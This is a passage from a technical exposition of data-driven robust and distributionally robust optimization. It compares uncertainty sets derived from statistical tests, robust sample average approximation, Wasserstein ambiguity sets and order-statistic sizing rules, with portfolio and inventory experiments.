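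This set can reflect both skewness and dependence, and it doesn't require known bounds. As the sample grows, Γ falls to zero and the support function approaches the true Conditional Value at Risk, as it does for the χ² set. The drawback is computation, because the set has no short formula. A solver has to search repeatedly for the combination that a proposed u violates most, and each search requires solving three linear programs.

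A simpler test for joint data uses only the mean and the covariance. Shawe-Taylor and Cristianini (2003), in *Estimating the moments of a random vector with applications*, bounded the error of an empirical mean independently of the number of dimensions. They extended the bound to higher moments and applied their results to machine learning, including the detection of novel data. Delage and Ye (2010), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization Under Moment Uncertainty with Application to Data-Driven Problems*, addressed decisions that go wrong because the analyst is unsure which distribution to use. Neither paper mentions hypothesis tests, but Bertsimas and colleagues interpret each method as the confidence region of a test and derive an uncertainty set from it.

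In the version based on Shawe-Taylor and Cristianini, the region contains every distribution whose mean is within Γ₁ of the sample mean μ̂ and whose covariance matrix is within Γ₂ of the sample covariance Σ̂. The support function is

δ*(v | U) = μ̂ᵀv + Γ₁·‖v‖ + √((1 − ε)/ε) · √(vᵀ(Σ̂ + Γ₂·I)v)

where I is the identity matrix. This describes an ellipsoid around the sample mean, widened on all sides by Γ₁. For ε = 10%, the factor √((1 − ε)/ε) is 3, so the set extends at least three standard deviations in every direction. A normal distribution would need only 1.28. The rest protects against every other distribution with the same mean and variance, however skewed. The version based on Delage and Ye measures both errors relative to Σ̂ and adds known bounds on u.

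| Test | What it assumes | Shape of the set | What the set can reflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Independent components, known bounds | Rounded, can be lopsided | Skewness of each component |
| Order statistics | Known bounds, separate records suffice | Box | Range of each component |
| Linear-convex ordering | Joint observations | Varies with the data | Skewness and dependence |
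| Mean and covariance | Joint observations, limited range | Widened ellipsoid | Correlation, but no skewness |

Bertsimas and colleagues drew the box, covariance and linear-convex-ordering sets for two independent components, one symmetric and one skewed, using 100 and 1,000 observations. The box had sharp corners. The covariance set did not reflect the skewness and included values that cannot occur. The linear-convex-ordering set included only possible values and had the smallest area of the three.

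### Bootstrapped thresholds

The thresholds Γ₁ and Γ₂ come from general inequalities that hold for every distribution inside a ball of known radius R. Γ₁, for instance, is proportional to R/√N no matter how tightly the data cluster within the ball. Bertsimas and colleagues replace both thresholds with bootstrapped ones. To show the difference, they used two independent standard normal components, cut off at R = 9.2, with α = 10% and 10,000 resamples.

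| Observations | Mean, general | Mean, bootstrapped | Covariance, general | Covariance, bootstrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | none | 0.805 | none | 1.161 |
| 50 | none | 0.382 | none | 0.585 |
| 100 | 3.814 | 0.262 | 75.291 | 0.427 |
| 500 | 1.706 | 0.105 | 33.671 | 0.157 |
| 50,000 | 0.171 | 0.011 | 3.367 | 0.018 |
| 100,000 | 0.121 | 0.008 | 2.381 | 0.013 |

"None" means that the general inequality does not apply to a sample that small. At N = 500, the bootstrap cuts the threshold for the mean from 1.706 to 0.105 and the threshold for the covariance from 33.671 to 0.157.

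If the sample mean is zero and the sample covariance is the identity, the support function for ε = 10% shows that the set extends 1.706 + 3·√34.671 ≈ 19.4 from the center with the general thresholds. No value of u can be further than 9.2 from the center, so the set excludes no possible value and the company gains nothing from its 500 observations. With the bootstrapped thresholds, the set extends 3.3, close to its limit of 3.

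The general thresholds for Delage and Ye's set don't exist at 50,000 observations. At 100,000 they exist but still allow a covariance about five times the sample covariance. The bootstrapped thresholds allow a covariance 1.154 times the sample covariance at 500 observations and 1.010 times at 100,000.

With bootstrapped thresholds, the guarantee is only asymptotic. Because the data in this example are normal, we can check how close the thresholds come to their stated level. If the test of the mean gets half of α, its exact threshold at N = 500 is 0.109. The bootstrapped threshold of 0.105 is slightly too small, so the error of the sample mean exceeds it in about 6.4% of samples instead of 5%. That difference seems acceptable for a set one sixth as wide, but heavy-tailed data could make the difference larger, and the company would have no exact threshold to compare with.

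Even with better thresholds, the sets are larger than some guarantees require. *Near-Optimal Ambiguity sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2015) compares popular ambiguity sets with the smallest convex set that satisfies a Bayesian guarantee as the data accumulate. Sets based on confidence regions are necessarily much larger than this smallest set. The published version, *Near-Optimal Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, covers distributions defined by a finite number of parameters.

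The excess arises because a confidence region must contain all the parameters at once, which requires a much larger set than protecting one linear constraint, as with the 100 normal components. The larger region has the advantage that its guarantee needs no prior.

### Ten assets with equal mean and variance

Bertsimas and colleagues tested the sets on a simulated market of ten independent assets. Asset i has a small gain with probability βᵢ = ½(1 + i/11) and a loss otherwise. All ten have a mean return of 0% and a standard deviation of 1%, but the losses become rarer and larger as i rises.

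| Asset | Gain (%) | Loss (%) | Probability of a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.913 | 1.095 | 45.5% |
| 5 | 0.612 | 1.633 | 27.3% |
| 9 | 0.316 | 3.162 | 9.1% |
| 10 | 0.218 | 4.583 | 4.5% |

An investor divides a budget among the assets, without short selling, to maximize the worst-case return over the uncertainty set. With α = ε = 10%, this guaranteed return should be at or below the portfolio's true 10% worst-case return, the level that the portfolio's return reaches or exceeds with probability 90%. The experiment omits the sets for independent components because the investor doesn't know in advance that the returns are independent. It includes, for comparison, a scenario method by Calafiore and Monastero that allows a plan to violate a small share of the sampled constraints.

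For each method, they computed the guaranteed return from one sample, an estimate by five-fold cross-validation, and the true 10% worst-case return of the resulting portfolio. They then repeated the experiment on 100 samples and averaged the true worst-case returns. All returns are in percent.

| Method | N | Guaranteed | Cross-validated | True, one sample | True, average of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
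| Box | 500 | −1.095 | −1.095 | −1.095 | −1.095 |
| Linear-convex ordering | 500 | −0.699 | −0.373 | −0.373 | −0.411 |
| Covariance set | 500 | −1.125 | −0.403 | −0.416 | −0.397 |
| Scenario method | 500 | −0.653 | −0.495 | −0.425 | −0.539 |
| Box | 2,000 | −1.095 | −1.095 | −1.095 | −1.095 |
| Linear-convex ordering | 2,000 | −0.890 | −0.428 | −0.395 | −0.411 |
| Covariance set | 2,000 | −1.306 | −0.400 | −0.417 | −0.396 |
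| Scenario method | 2,000 | −0.739 | −0.426 | −0.549 | −0.451 |

The box does worst, and more data do not improve its result. Even the rarest loss has a probability of 4.5%, well above the 1% that the box can exclude for each asset, so the box includes the case where all ten assets take their full loss at once. The investor's best choice is then to put everything into asset 1, which has the smallest loss.

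The covariance set leads to roughly equal holdings because its test cannot distinguish between the assets. This portfolio performs well here and hardly changes from sample to sample. The linear-convex-ordering set detects the skewness, and its portfolio holds slightly less of the assets with rare, large losses, but on average it performs no better than the covariance set's portfolio. Detecting skewness takes data, and estimation errors may cancel the benefit of the extra information. The scenario method produces similar portfolios, but they vary more from sample to sample.

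Three methods guarantee lower returns with 2,000 observations than with 500, which is puzzling because more data should tighten the guarantees. With the true mean and covariance, the covariance set would guarantee −0.949 for equal holdings, and sampling noise can hardly explain its move from −1.125 to −1.306. Bertsimas and colleagues do not comment on this. They write that linear-convex ordering performs noticeably better with the larger sample, but its average is −0.411 at both sizes. These details do not change the broad ranking, in which the box is far behind the rest.

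The score can also mislead, because it ignores the size of losses that occur less than 10% of the time. Asset 9 loses money with a probability just under 10%, so a portfolio with everything in asset 9 has a true 10% worst-case return of +0.316%. This beats every portfolio in the table, although it loses 3.16% about one time in eleven. The sets lead to other portfolios for good reason, since asset 9 returns −2.85% on average in its worst tenth of outcomes. Like the shop's χ² set, they protect against more than the stated requirement.

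### A smaller set and a worse portfolio

The covariance set contains returns that cannot occur, such as a loss of 3% on asset 1. An investor who knows the possible range of each return can remove them by intersecting the set with the known bounds, which excludes no return that could occur. With this smaller set, however, the investor put everything into asset 1, as with the box. Delage and Ye's set, which already includes the known bounds, gave the same portfolio.

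The figures for N = 500 show why. Under the covariance set alone, the equally divided portfolio has a guaranteed return of −1.125%, and asset 1 alone has a guarantee of about −3% or worse. Once the investor knows that asset 1 never loses more than 1.095%, asset 1's guarantee rises to −1.095%, slightly better than the equally divided portfolio's old guarantee. This loss limit shrinks the set, but the set still contains an outcome in which every asset returns about −1.095%, so no diversified portfolio can have a better guarantee than asset 1 alone.

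The guaranteed return therefore rose by 0.03 percentage points, while the true 10% worst-case return in the same sample fell from −0.416% to −1.095%. The optimization correctly maximized the guarantee, but this favored asset 1 because its guarantee was exact, while the diversified portfolio's was far too pessimistic. With enough data, the guarantee for equal holdings would approach −0.949% and again exceed the guarantee for asset 1.

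Bertsimas and colleagues conclude that a set's size alone cannot predict its performance. A smaller set always gives a guarantee at least as good, but it can lead to a worse plan.

### Choosing among the sets

A company that intersects all the sets that suit its data, to avoid choosing one, can lose the guarantee. Suppose two products have independent daily demands, each equal to 50 with probability 5% and otherwise 10 or 20. One set limits the first demand to 20 and lets the second go up to 50, and the other does the reverse. Each set contains the next pair of demands with probability 95%, so a constraint that holds throughout either set fails with probability at most 5%. Their intersection limits both demands to 20. A warehouse for 40 units can hold every pair of demands in the intersection but is too small on 9.75% of days.

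Solving the problem with every set and keeping the one with the best guaranteed return also fails. As with optimized violation levels, this favors sets that are too small because the sample is misleading. It does not identify good portfolios either. At N = 500, it would rank the box above the covariance set, although the box's portfolio is far worse.

Bertsimas and colleagues recommend splitting the data instead. The company builds k candidate sets from one half, solves the problem with each, and picks the plan that does best on the other half. In the 2014 version of their paper, they wrote that the chosen set keeps confidence 1 − α because the halves are independent. The published version correctly lowers this to 1 − kα. The k sets can fail on different samples, so the chance that at least one fails can be as high as kα. The company may then choose an invalid set even though the second half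 is independent, because a set that is too small can produce a plan with a better average result on that half.

With four sets at α = 10%, the confidence is therefore only 60%. To get back to 90%, the company has to build each set at α = 2.5%, which makes all of them larger, and it has only half the data to build them from. Using held-out data to size a single set of fixed shape avoids the factor k, and a proof is available.

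When the sample is too small to split in half, Bertsimas and colleagues use cross-validation, as in the portfolio experiment. They divide the 500 returns into five parts, build each set from four of them, and test the portfolio on the fifth. They repeat this with each part as the test part and average the results. They have no proof that the chosen set keeps its guarantee, and rely on experience with cross-validation in machine learning. They propose choosing α and ε the same way when the application does not determine them.

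In the experiment, cross-validation reliably identified the box as a poor choice, but it was less reliable at ranking close competitors. At N = 2,000, it estimated returns of −0.400 for the covariance set and −0.428 for linear-convex ordering. The true returns in that sample were −0.417 and −0.395, so it ranked the two in the wrong order. It also estimated −0.426 for the scenario method, whose portfolio had a true return of −0.549. An investor can use cross-validation to rule out a set that suits the problem badly, but not to choose between sets whose estimates differ by a few hundredths of a percentage point.

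## Testing the whole distribution: robust sample average approximation

A shop that restocks every day may care more about its average cost over the year than about how often it runs out. It then wants the plan x with the lowest expected cost E[c(x, u)], where c(x, u) is the cost of plan x when demand is u. This problem has a sample risk α but no violation level ε.

The standard method is sample average approximation (SAA), which picks the plan with the lowest average cost over the N observations. SAA is usually easy to compute, and its plans converge to the best one as N grows. But it favors plans that happened to have low costs in the sample, so the chosen plan's sample average tends to understate its true expected cost. On average, this sample average is no higher than the expected cost of the best possible plan.

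Bertsimas, Gupta and Kallus (2014), in *Robust Sample Average Approximation*, replace the sample average with a worst case over distributions. Before looking at the data, the analyst fixes α and picks a goodness-of-fit test, which checks the data against one fully specified distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov and χ² tests are examples. The confidence region of the test serves as the ambiguity set, and the plan minimizes

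max { E_P[c(x, u)] : P survives the test }

This method, robust SAA, needs no uncertainty set for u and no convex bound on the Value at Risk.

### Significance and consistency

If the test has level α, the region contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − α, as with the χ² set. When it does, the minimized worst-case cost is an upper bound on the true cost of the chosen plan. This guarantee holds at any sample size if the threshold is exact, as it is for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test with continuous data.

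Convergence to the best plan depends on which wrong distributions the test eventually rejects. A test is consistent if it rejects any fixed wrong distribution with probability approaching 1 as N grows. Robust SAA needs a stronger property, because the worst case can come from a different wrong distribution at each sample size. Bertsimas and colleagues therefore define uniform consistency, which requires that, with probability 1, the test keeps rejecting members of any sequence of candidate distributions that does not converge to the true one.

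"Robust Sample Average Approximation" proves that the guaranteed cost and the plans converge for every cost function that meets mild continuity and growth conditions if and only if the test is uniformly consistent. The χ² test and the G-test are uniformly consistent when u has a known list of possible values, and so is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for a single continuous quantity. The linear-convex-ordering test is uniformly consistent for bounded data. The paper conjectures that this also holds for unbounded data but does not prove it.

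Tests of the mean and covariance are not consistent. They correspond to moment ambiguity sets, which the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) defines as all distributions for which the expected values of chosen functions lie in a given set. A distribution with the right mean and covariance but the wrong shape stays in such a set however many observations the company collects. If the plan is expensive under that distribution, the guaranteed cost stays too high.

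Testing only the mean and covariance does no harm when the cost depends on the distribution only through them, as a cost that is quadratic in u does. Testing each component separately leaves their dependence unknown, but this doesn't matter if the total cost is a sum of one cost per component. A company can therefore use an inconsistent test safely if it knows that the test checks every feature of the distribution that its cost function depends on.

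If demand is unbounded, the worst-case expected cost is infinite for most practical cost functions, because the Kolmogorov–Smirnov band includes distributions that put a small probability on arbitrarily high demand. Bertsimas and colleagues therefore add a second test, for example of the mean, and keep only the distributions that pass both. The significance levels of the two tests add up to α.

### The inventory experiment

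Bertsimas and colleagues tested the method on a product for which each unit left over costs 1 and each missing unit costs 19. With these costs, the best order quantity is the 95% quantile of demand. In the main experiment, demand is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 50, cut off at 0 and 250, and α is 20%. They ran each method on many samples of each size.

With 100 observations, the SAA estimate was below the cost of the best possible order in 65% of samples. The bound from Delage and Ye's moment set was valid, but it converged to a bound that Herbert Scarf derived in 1958 for a decision maker who knows only the mean and standard deviation, rather than to the best cost. Bootstrapping the thresholds lowered the bound at finite sample sizes but left the limit unchanged. For this product, Scarf's bound is √19 ≈ 4.36 standard deviations of demand, while the best order for normally distributed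 demand without cutoffs costs 2.06 standard deviations. A company that relies on the first two moments can therefore guarantee only a cost about twice the best one, even with unlimited data.

With the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, robust SAA gave a valid bound that converged to the best cost. Up to 1,000 observations, its orders also varied much less from sample to sample than those of SAA. The results were similar for two other demand distributions and for four other tests of the whole distribution, so Bertsimas and colleagues recommend the test that leads to the simplest optimization problem. They also tried three products sharing a capacity of 250 units, with a separate test at level 6.67% for each. The guarantees converged again, as the theory predicts for a sum of separate costs.

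The stability of the orders has a less flattering explanation at small sample sizes. Let Γ be the half-width of the band. The worst distribution moves probability from demands near the order to the extremes, up to Γ at each end. Balancing the two extremes gives the order

0.95·q₊ + 0.05·q₋

where q₊ and q₋ are the sample quantiles at levels 0.95 + Γ and 0.95 − Γ, and q₊ is 250 if its level exceeds 1. The table shows the result for samples that match the true distribution exactly.

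| Observations | Order | Guaranteed cost | True expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 238 | 238 | 135 |
| 100 | 245 | 162 | 143 |
| 1,000 | 204 | 142 | 107 |
| 10,000 | 187 | 114 | 99 |
| Limit | 182 | 99 | 99 |

The first hundred observations lower the guaranteed cost by almost a third, yet the resulting order is slightly worse than the one chosen without data. These observations show that very low demand is rare, which removes a reason to order less, but ruling out a demand of 250 on one day in twenty takes about 455 observations. Until then, 95% of the weight in the formula is on the known upper bound, which is the same in every sample, so the order hardly varies.

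The guaranteed cost can also help a company decide whether to collect more data. Bertsimas and colleagues approximate the amount by which one more observation lowers it as

q·(c(x, lowest demand) + c(x, highest demand)) / (2·N^(3/2))

where q is 1.07 for α = 20%. With 1,000 observations, the next one is worth about 0.02 per order. SAA cannot supply this figure, since its cost estimate rises on average as the sample grows.

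### A t-test bound that fails for rare, large losses

A simpler way to get a bound is to split the data. The analyst finds the SAA plan on one half and computes its cost for each observation in the other half. If these N/2 costs have mean m and standard deviation s, the bound on the expected cost is

m + t·s / √(N/2)

where t is the 1 − α quantile of Student's t distribution with N/2 − 1 degrees of freedom. In the inventory experiment, this two-sample bound was valid, although the variance of the orders was about twice that of ordinary SAA because only half the data determined each order.

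The bound failed in a second experiment, in which Bertsimas and colleagues looked for the portfolio of ten assets with the lowest Conditional Value at Risk at the 10% level. Each return combined a normally distributed market factor with an independent part that occasionally produced very large losses. The two-sample bound should have held in 80% of samples but held in only about 50–60%. Replacing the t-test with the bootstrap gave similar results, and the t approximation became acceptable only with more than ten million observations.

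The failure occurs when the second half of the data contains no very large loss. Both m and s are then too low, so the margin is smallest when it should be largest. The losses follow a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 2.05, just above the value of 2 at which the variance becomes infinite. Bertsimas and colleagues argue that long tails like this are common in finance.

Robust SAA with the linear-convex-ordering test gave a valid bound in every sample, and at every sample size its portfolios were closer on average to the best one than those of the other methods. The test used a bootstrapped threshold, so the result is empirical evidence rather than a finite-sample proof. The bound was also larger than necessary, since it held in all samples when it only needed to hold in 80% of them.

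### The cost of covering the distribution

The same excess appears in the inventory problem. With 1,000 observations, the guaranteed cost is 142 and the best possible cost is 99. The average cost of the best order over 1,000 days has a standard error of about 3, so a normal approximation would give an upper bound of about 101 for that order. The guarantee's margin is wider because its region contains the whole demand distribution, although the shop only needs a bound on one average.

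For a finite list of possible values, the excess has a simple form. If the χ² threshold is q, the worst-case expected cost for a large sample is approximately

sample average + √q · standard error

With 21 possible values and α = 10%, the threshold has 20 degrees of freedom and √q is 5.33, whereas 1.28 standard errors are enough for a fixed plan by the central limit theorem. The gap between the two grows with the number of possible values, even if the plan and its costs stay the same.

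Lam (2016), in *Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, removes this dependence. The set contains only reweighted versions of the sample, with weights wᵢ that add up to 1 and satisfy

−2 Σ ln(N·wᵢ) ≤ χ²(1, 1 − α)

The threshold has one degree of freedom, however many values u can take. For a fixed plan, the lowest and highest expected costs over the set form an interval. Lam proves that this interval contains the true expected cost exactly when a likelihood-ratio statistic for that cost is below the threshold. For large samples, this happens with probability close to 1 − α.

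If u is continuous, this set never contains the true distribution, because its distributions give no probability to unobserved values. The bound on the cost still holds, so a set of distributions can be large enough for the decision without containing the true one.

The one-degree-of-freedom threshold is for a plan fixed in advance. To cover all candidate plans at once, Lam uses a larger threshold, based on the largest of many dependent χ² variables, one for each plan. This threshold depends on how much the plans' costs differ from each other, not on the number of possible values. Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, extend the approach to a family of divergences and construct confidence intervals for the lowest achievable expected cost.

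These smaller sets give up the finite-sample guarantee. They rely on the same kind of normal approximation as the two-sample bound, and no reweighting of the sample can account for a loss larger than any observed so far. Giving up the guarantee seems reasonable for the inventory problem, where demand is bounded. The whole-distribution test had a clear advantage for the ten assets with rare, large losses because it did not depend on the average cost being nearly normal.

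### A smaller set with a Bayesian guarantee

Vishal Gupta's *Near-Optimal Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization* showed that confidence regions are much larger than a Bayesian guarantee requires. The paper covers constraints that are concave in the distribution's parameters θ, such as the probabilities of n possible values. These include every limit on an expected cost, which is linear in the probabilities, and every limit on a Conditional Value at Risk.

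Gupta replaces the usual guarantee with one about the posterior distribution of θ, which combines a prior with the data. Every plan that satisfies the robust constraint must satisfy the true one with posterior probability at least 1 − α. For a manager who stocks many products, a confidence region limits the share of violations among products with the same true demand distribution, whose sales records may differ. Gupta's guarantee limits that share among products with the same sales records, whose true distributions may differ.

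The construction follows the same three steps as before, with θ as the uncertain quantity and its posterior as the distribution. For n possible values and a uniform prior, one set limits the relative entropy between the posterior mean and a candidate distribution to ln(1/α)/(N + n). The confidence region from the G-test limits the corresponding relative entropy to χ²(n − 1, 1 − α)/(2N), which grows with n.

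| Set, at α = 10% | Margin in standard errors |
|---|---|
| Smallest possible for large samples | 1.28 |
| Gupta's relative-entropy set | 2.15 |
| Gupta's χ² set | 3.00 |
| Confidence region, 3 possible values | 2.15 |
| Confidence region, 21 possible values | 5.33 |
| Confidence region, 72 possible values | 9.31 |

The relative-entropy set doesn't reduce the margin for the shop with three demand levels, but it cuts the margin by more than three quarters when there are 72 values. In general, the ratio of a confidence region's size to the smallest possible size grows with √n.

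Gupta tested the sets on a simulated market that drew monthly returns for twelve industry indices from 72 historical months, all equally likely. The investor wanted the highest worst-case expected return with a Conditional Value at Risk of at most 3%, again with α = 10%. SAA portfolios exceeded this limit in about half of the 1,000 samples, even for large N. Portfolios from confidence regions stayed within the limit but were very cautious. With about 250 observations, the only portfolio this method could guarantee for some samples was to invest nothing. The smaller sets kept the risk below 3% in at least 90% of samples, with returns reasonably close to those of SAA.

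The smaller sets give a weaker guarantee, however. Gupta proves that a closed convex set has the usual repeated-sampling guarantee for all linear constraints simultaneously if and only if it is a confidence region. If the true θ lies outside the set, some plane separates it from the set, and the corresponding constraint holds throughout the set but fails at the true θ. The set must therefore contain the true θ to protect every plan that might satisfy the robust constraint. A smaller set protects each individual plan with high probability, but different plans can fail on different samples.

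This matters if the robust problem has several optimal plans and the company chooses between them with new information, such as a second dataset. Gupta shows that the Bayesian guarantee can then fail, while the guarantee from a confidence region still holds. The problem doesn't arise if the choice depends only on the original data. Gupta also proves that, for large samples, the chosen plan has the usual repeated-sampling guarantee if the true problem has a single optimal plan, its constraints are linear in θ, and some regularity conditions hold.

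The objection to full coverage therefore holds when an optimizer computes a single plan from the data in a fixed way, but not when a company publishes the set and lets several departments, each with its own costs and data, use it to choose their plans.

### Wasserstein sets

A set based on reweighting cannot include values near the observed ones, which is a drawback for continuous quantities. The Wasserstein distance takes closeness into account by measuring the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another. A Wasserstein ball of radius r around the sample contains every distribution within distance r of it. If a change of one unit in u changes the cost by at most L, the worst-case expected cost over the ball exceeds the sample average by at most L·r.

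In *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015) chose the radius of the Wasserstein ball so that it contains the true distribution with a stated confidence at any sample size. With d uncertain components, this radius shrinks at the rate N^(−1/d) when d is above 2. For ten components, halving the radius takes 1,024 times as much data. Halving the error in the estimated average cost of a fixed plan takes four times as much.

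The rate is slow because the Wasserstein distance equals the largest difference in expected value over all functions that change by at most one unit per unit of u. A ball that contains the true distribution protects every such cost function at once, including many unrelated to the company's problem. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn call the plans over-conservative. The true distribution lies outside their ball far less often than the stated confidence allows, and they advise users to set the radius by bootstrapping or cross-validation.

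*Structured ambiguity sets for distributionally robust optimization* (Chaouach, Oomen and Boskos, 2023) improves the convergence rate without giving up coverage when groups of components are independent. It builds the set from lower-dimensional pieces, each of which needs less data. The gain requires independence, which an investor in stocks, for example, could rarely assume.

Other researchers dropped the coverage requirement. Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, credits Blanchet and coauthors with the first rule for choosing the radius that avoids the slow rate. Their ball only has to contain some distribution under which the truly best plan is also optimal, and *Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions* (2024) describes them as looking for the smallest radius with this property. That radius shrinks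 at the rate N^(−1/2), but the result is asymptotic. Gao obtains the same rate with a finite-sample bound that allows the true cost to exceed the robust cost by a small remainder.

| Set | Rate at which it shrinks | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| χ² region for n values | √(n/N) | The distribution, hence every plan and cost |
| Reweighted sample, one degree of freedom | N^(−1/2) | The expected cost of a fixed plan, for large N |
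| Gupta's Bayesian sets | N^(−1/2) | Each plan separately, with posterior probability |
| Wasserstein ball, full coverage | N^(−1/d) | The distribution, at any N |
| Wasserstein ball, Blanchet and coauthors | N^(−1/2) | A distribution with the same best plan, for large N |
| Wasserstein ball, Gao | N^(−1/2) | The expected cost, at finite N, up to a remainder |

### Recent rules for choosing the radius

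Work from 2026 continues in both directions. *Local-discrepancy ambiguity sets for distributionally robust optimization* (2026) still aims for coverage and estimates the smallest radius that achieves it. The procedure estimates the radius required for each distribution in a finite list of candidates and uses the largest. This avoids the loose constants of the general theory, but the stated confidence depends on how well the list represents the true distribution.

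*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) compares the coverage radius with a radius from conformal prediction, a method that uses past observations to set a limit for the next one. The conformal radius is large enough to control the quantile of interest, but a ball of that radius is generally not guaranteed to contain the distribution. The paper suggests using the conformal radius as a reference value or a starting point for choosing a practical radius.

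*Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) gives the rule that addresses the company's problem most directly. Its synthetic experiments use the loss z + 20·max(y − z, 0) for an order z and a demand y between 0 and 1. This loss differs from the cost in the inventory experiment only by a term that the order cannot affect, so the best order is again the 95% quantile.

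For each candidate radius, the procedure computes the plan and its guaranteed cost, then checks how often the guarantee holds on batches of validation data. It recomputes the plan each time because a larger radius does not always make the guarantee hold more often. If no candidate reaches the target frequency, the procedure doubles the largest radius until one does, up to a maximum of 1. At a radius of 1, the set includes every distribution on the interval, and ordering the maximum makes the guarantee hold in every batch. So the search can always reach its target, even when the model behind the set is badly wrong.

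Ordinary cross-validation chooses the radius with the lowest validation cost and sets no target for how often the guarantee must hold. It may select a radius whose plan has a low average cost but whose guaranteed cost is often too low. Even with a target, the share of batches in which the guarantee held is only an estimate, and a search over many radii can pick one that reached the target by luck.

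## Setting the size of the set on held-out data

The χ² set and related sets get their shape and size from the same test. In *Learning-based Robust Optimization*, Hong, Huang and Lam (2017) instead learn the shape of the set from one part of the data and use the rest only to set its size.

Their set has to contain the next draw with probability at least 1 − ε, with confidence 1 − α over samples. A plan that satisfies the constraint at every value in the set can then fail only when u lands outside it, which happens with probability at most ε. The constraint doesn't have to be concave in u, and the same guarantee covers any number of constraints at once. A shop that wants demand to stay within five units of a forecast no longer has to write two constraints and divide ε between them. However, a constraint rarely needs this much coverage, as the ball of radius 1.645 for 100 normal components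 showed.

### Reducing each observation to one number

Suppose a shop has 120 days of records for two products that share a warehouse. In the first 60 days, demand averages 20 and 30 units, with standard deviations of 4 and 6 and no correlation. This suggests an ellipse centered on the two averages, and each day gets a score for how far it lies from the center:

t(u) = (u₁ − 20)²/16 + (u₂ − 30)²/36

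A day with demands of 28 and 33 scores 4 + 0.25 = 4.25. The uncertainty set contains every u with a score of at most s, so only s is left to choose. The shop scores the other 60 days and sets s to the largest score. If that is 9.4, about what normally distributed demand would give, the set is an ellipse that extends 3.07 standard deviations in every direction. The largest total demand in the set is 72.1 units, so the warehouse needs room for that much.

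For an ellipsoid in more dimensions, the score is (u − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(u − μ), where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the first part of the data. For a polytope, it is the factor by which the polytope has to be scaled around an interior point for its boundary to reach u. If the data form clusters, the analyst can fit one ellipsoid to each cluster and use their union. The score of a point is then the smallest of its scores for the individual ellipsoids, because the point only has to lie in one of them. For an intersection, the score is the largest of the individual scores, because the point has to lie in every set.

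A union of ellipsoids is still easy to optimize over, since the constraint can be enforced on each ellipsoid separately. In a test with five clusters in eleven dimensions, Hong and colleagues reached a minimum objective of −1,090.57 with a union and −845.97 with a single ellipsoid, which had to include the empty space between the clusters.

All of this requires held-out observations of u itself. The shop can score a day because it knows what customers bought.

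### Which order statistic to take

Let q be the true 1 − ε quantile of the score. The set is large enough exactly when s is at least q. The analyst doesn't know q but has M held-out scores and sets s to the r-th smallest.

This choice is too small only if at least r of the scores fall below q. Each score does so with probability 1 − ε, independently of the others, so the number below q has a binomial distribution. The analyst takes the smallest r for which

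Σ (k = 0 to r − 1) C(M, k) · (1 − ε)^k · ε^(M−k) ≥ 1 − α

If M is too small, no r satisfies this. As for the company that planned for the lowest content among its assayed lots, (1 − ε)^M must be at most α, so the analyst needs

M ≥ log α / log(1 − ε)

For α = ε = 5% this is 58.4, so 59 held-out observations are enough.

With 60 held-out days, the largest score is below q with probability 4.6%, which is acceptable. The second largest is below q with probability 19.2%, so the shop has to take the largest. With 100 days, the second largest is below q with probability 3.7% and the third largest with probability 11.8%, so the shop takes the second largest, which is the 99th smallest.

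| Held-out observations | Rank to take | Actual confidence | Average probability outside the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 59th | 95.2% | 1.7% |
| 60 | 60th | 95.4% | 1.6% |
| 92 | 92nd | 99.1% | 1.1% |
| 93 | 92nd | 95.0% | 2.1% |
| 100 | 99th | 96.3% | 2.0% |
| 124 | 122nd | 95.0% | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 962nd | 95.6% | 3.9% |

Because ranks are whole numbers, the actual confidence rises and falls as M grows. Holding out 92 observations gives 99.1% confidence, more than the 95% target, and makes the set larger than holding out 93 would. An analyst with some freedom in how to split the data should therefore hold out 59, 93 or 124 observations, where the confidence has just dropped back to about 95%, and use the rest to determine the shape.

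The last column shows how far the set's coverage exceeds what is required. The largest of 60 scores leaves out 1.6% of draws on average, although the shop would accept 5%. The difference allows for an unlucky sample, and it shrinks as M grows. Hong and colleagues prove that in the limit the set covers 1 − ε of the draws and has confidence 1 − α. Their theorem assumes that the score has a continuous distribution, but the guarantee still holds with ties, because ties can only lower the chance that a score falls strictly below q.

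*Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) traces the rule to a 1941 paper by Wilks. *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems* cites a later proof by Robbins that only order statistics can give such limits without assumptions about the distribution. Nuclear engineers have used the rule since the early 1990s, when the German nuclear safety institute GRS introduced it to their field, according to *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017). In the usual version, they run a reactor simulation 59 times with random inputs and treat the highest result as an upper limit.

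Pál and Makai, in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, object that repeating the search has a non-negligible probability of giving a higher limit. For the highest of 59 runs, the probability is exactly one half. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which only requires the limit to be above the 95% quantile in 95% of searches, but it means the limit depends heavily on chance. A limit set at a lower rank in a larger sample varies less. If the shop sized its warehouse directly on total demand, the capacity would have a standard deviation of about 3 units with 60 held-out days and about half a unit with 1,000.

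### Why the number of dimensions doesn't matter

The rule for r uses M, α and ε, but not the number of products or decisions. Each held-out observation enters the calculation as a single score, however many components u has, so the analyst only has to estimate one quantile of that score.

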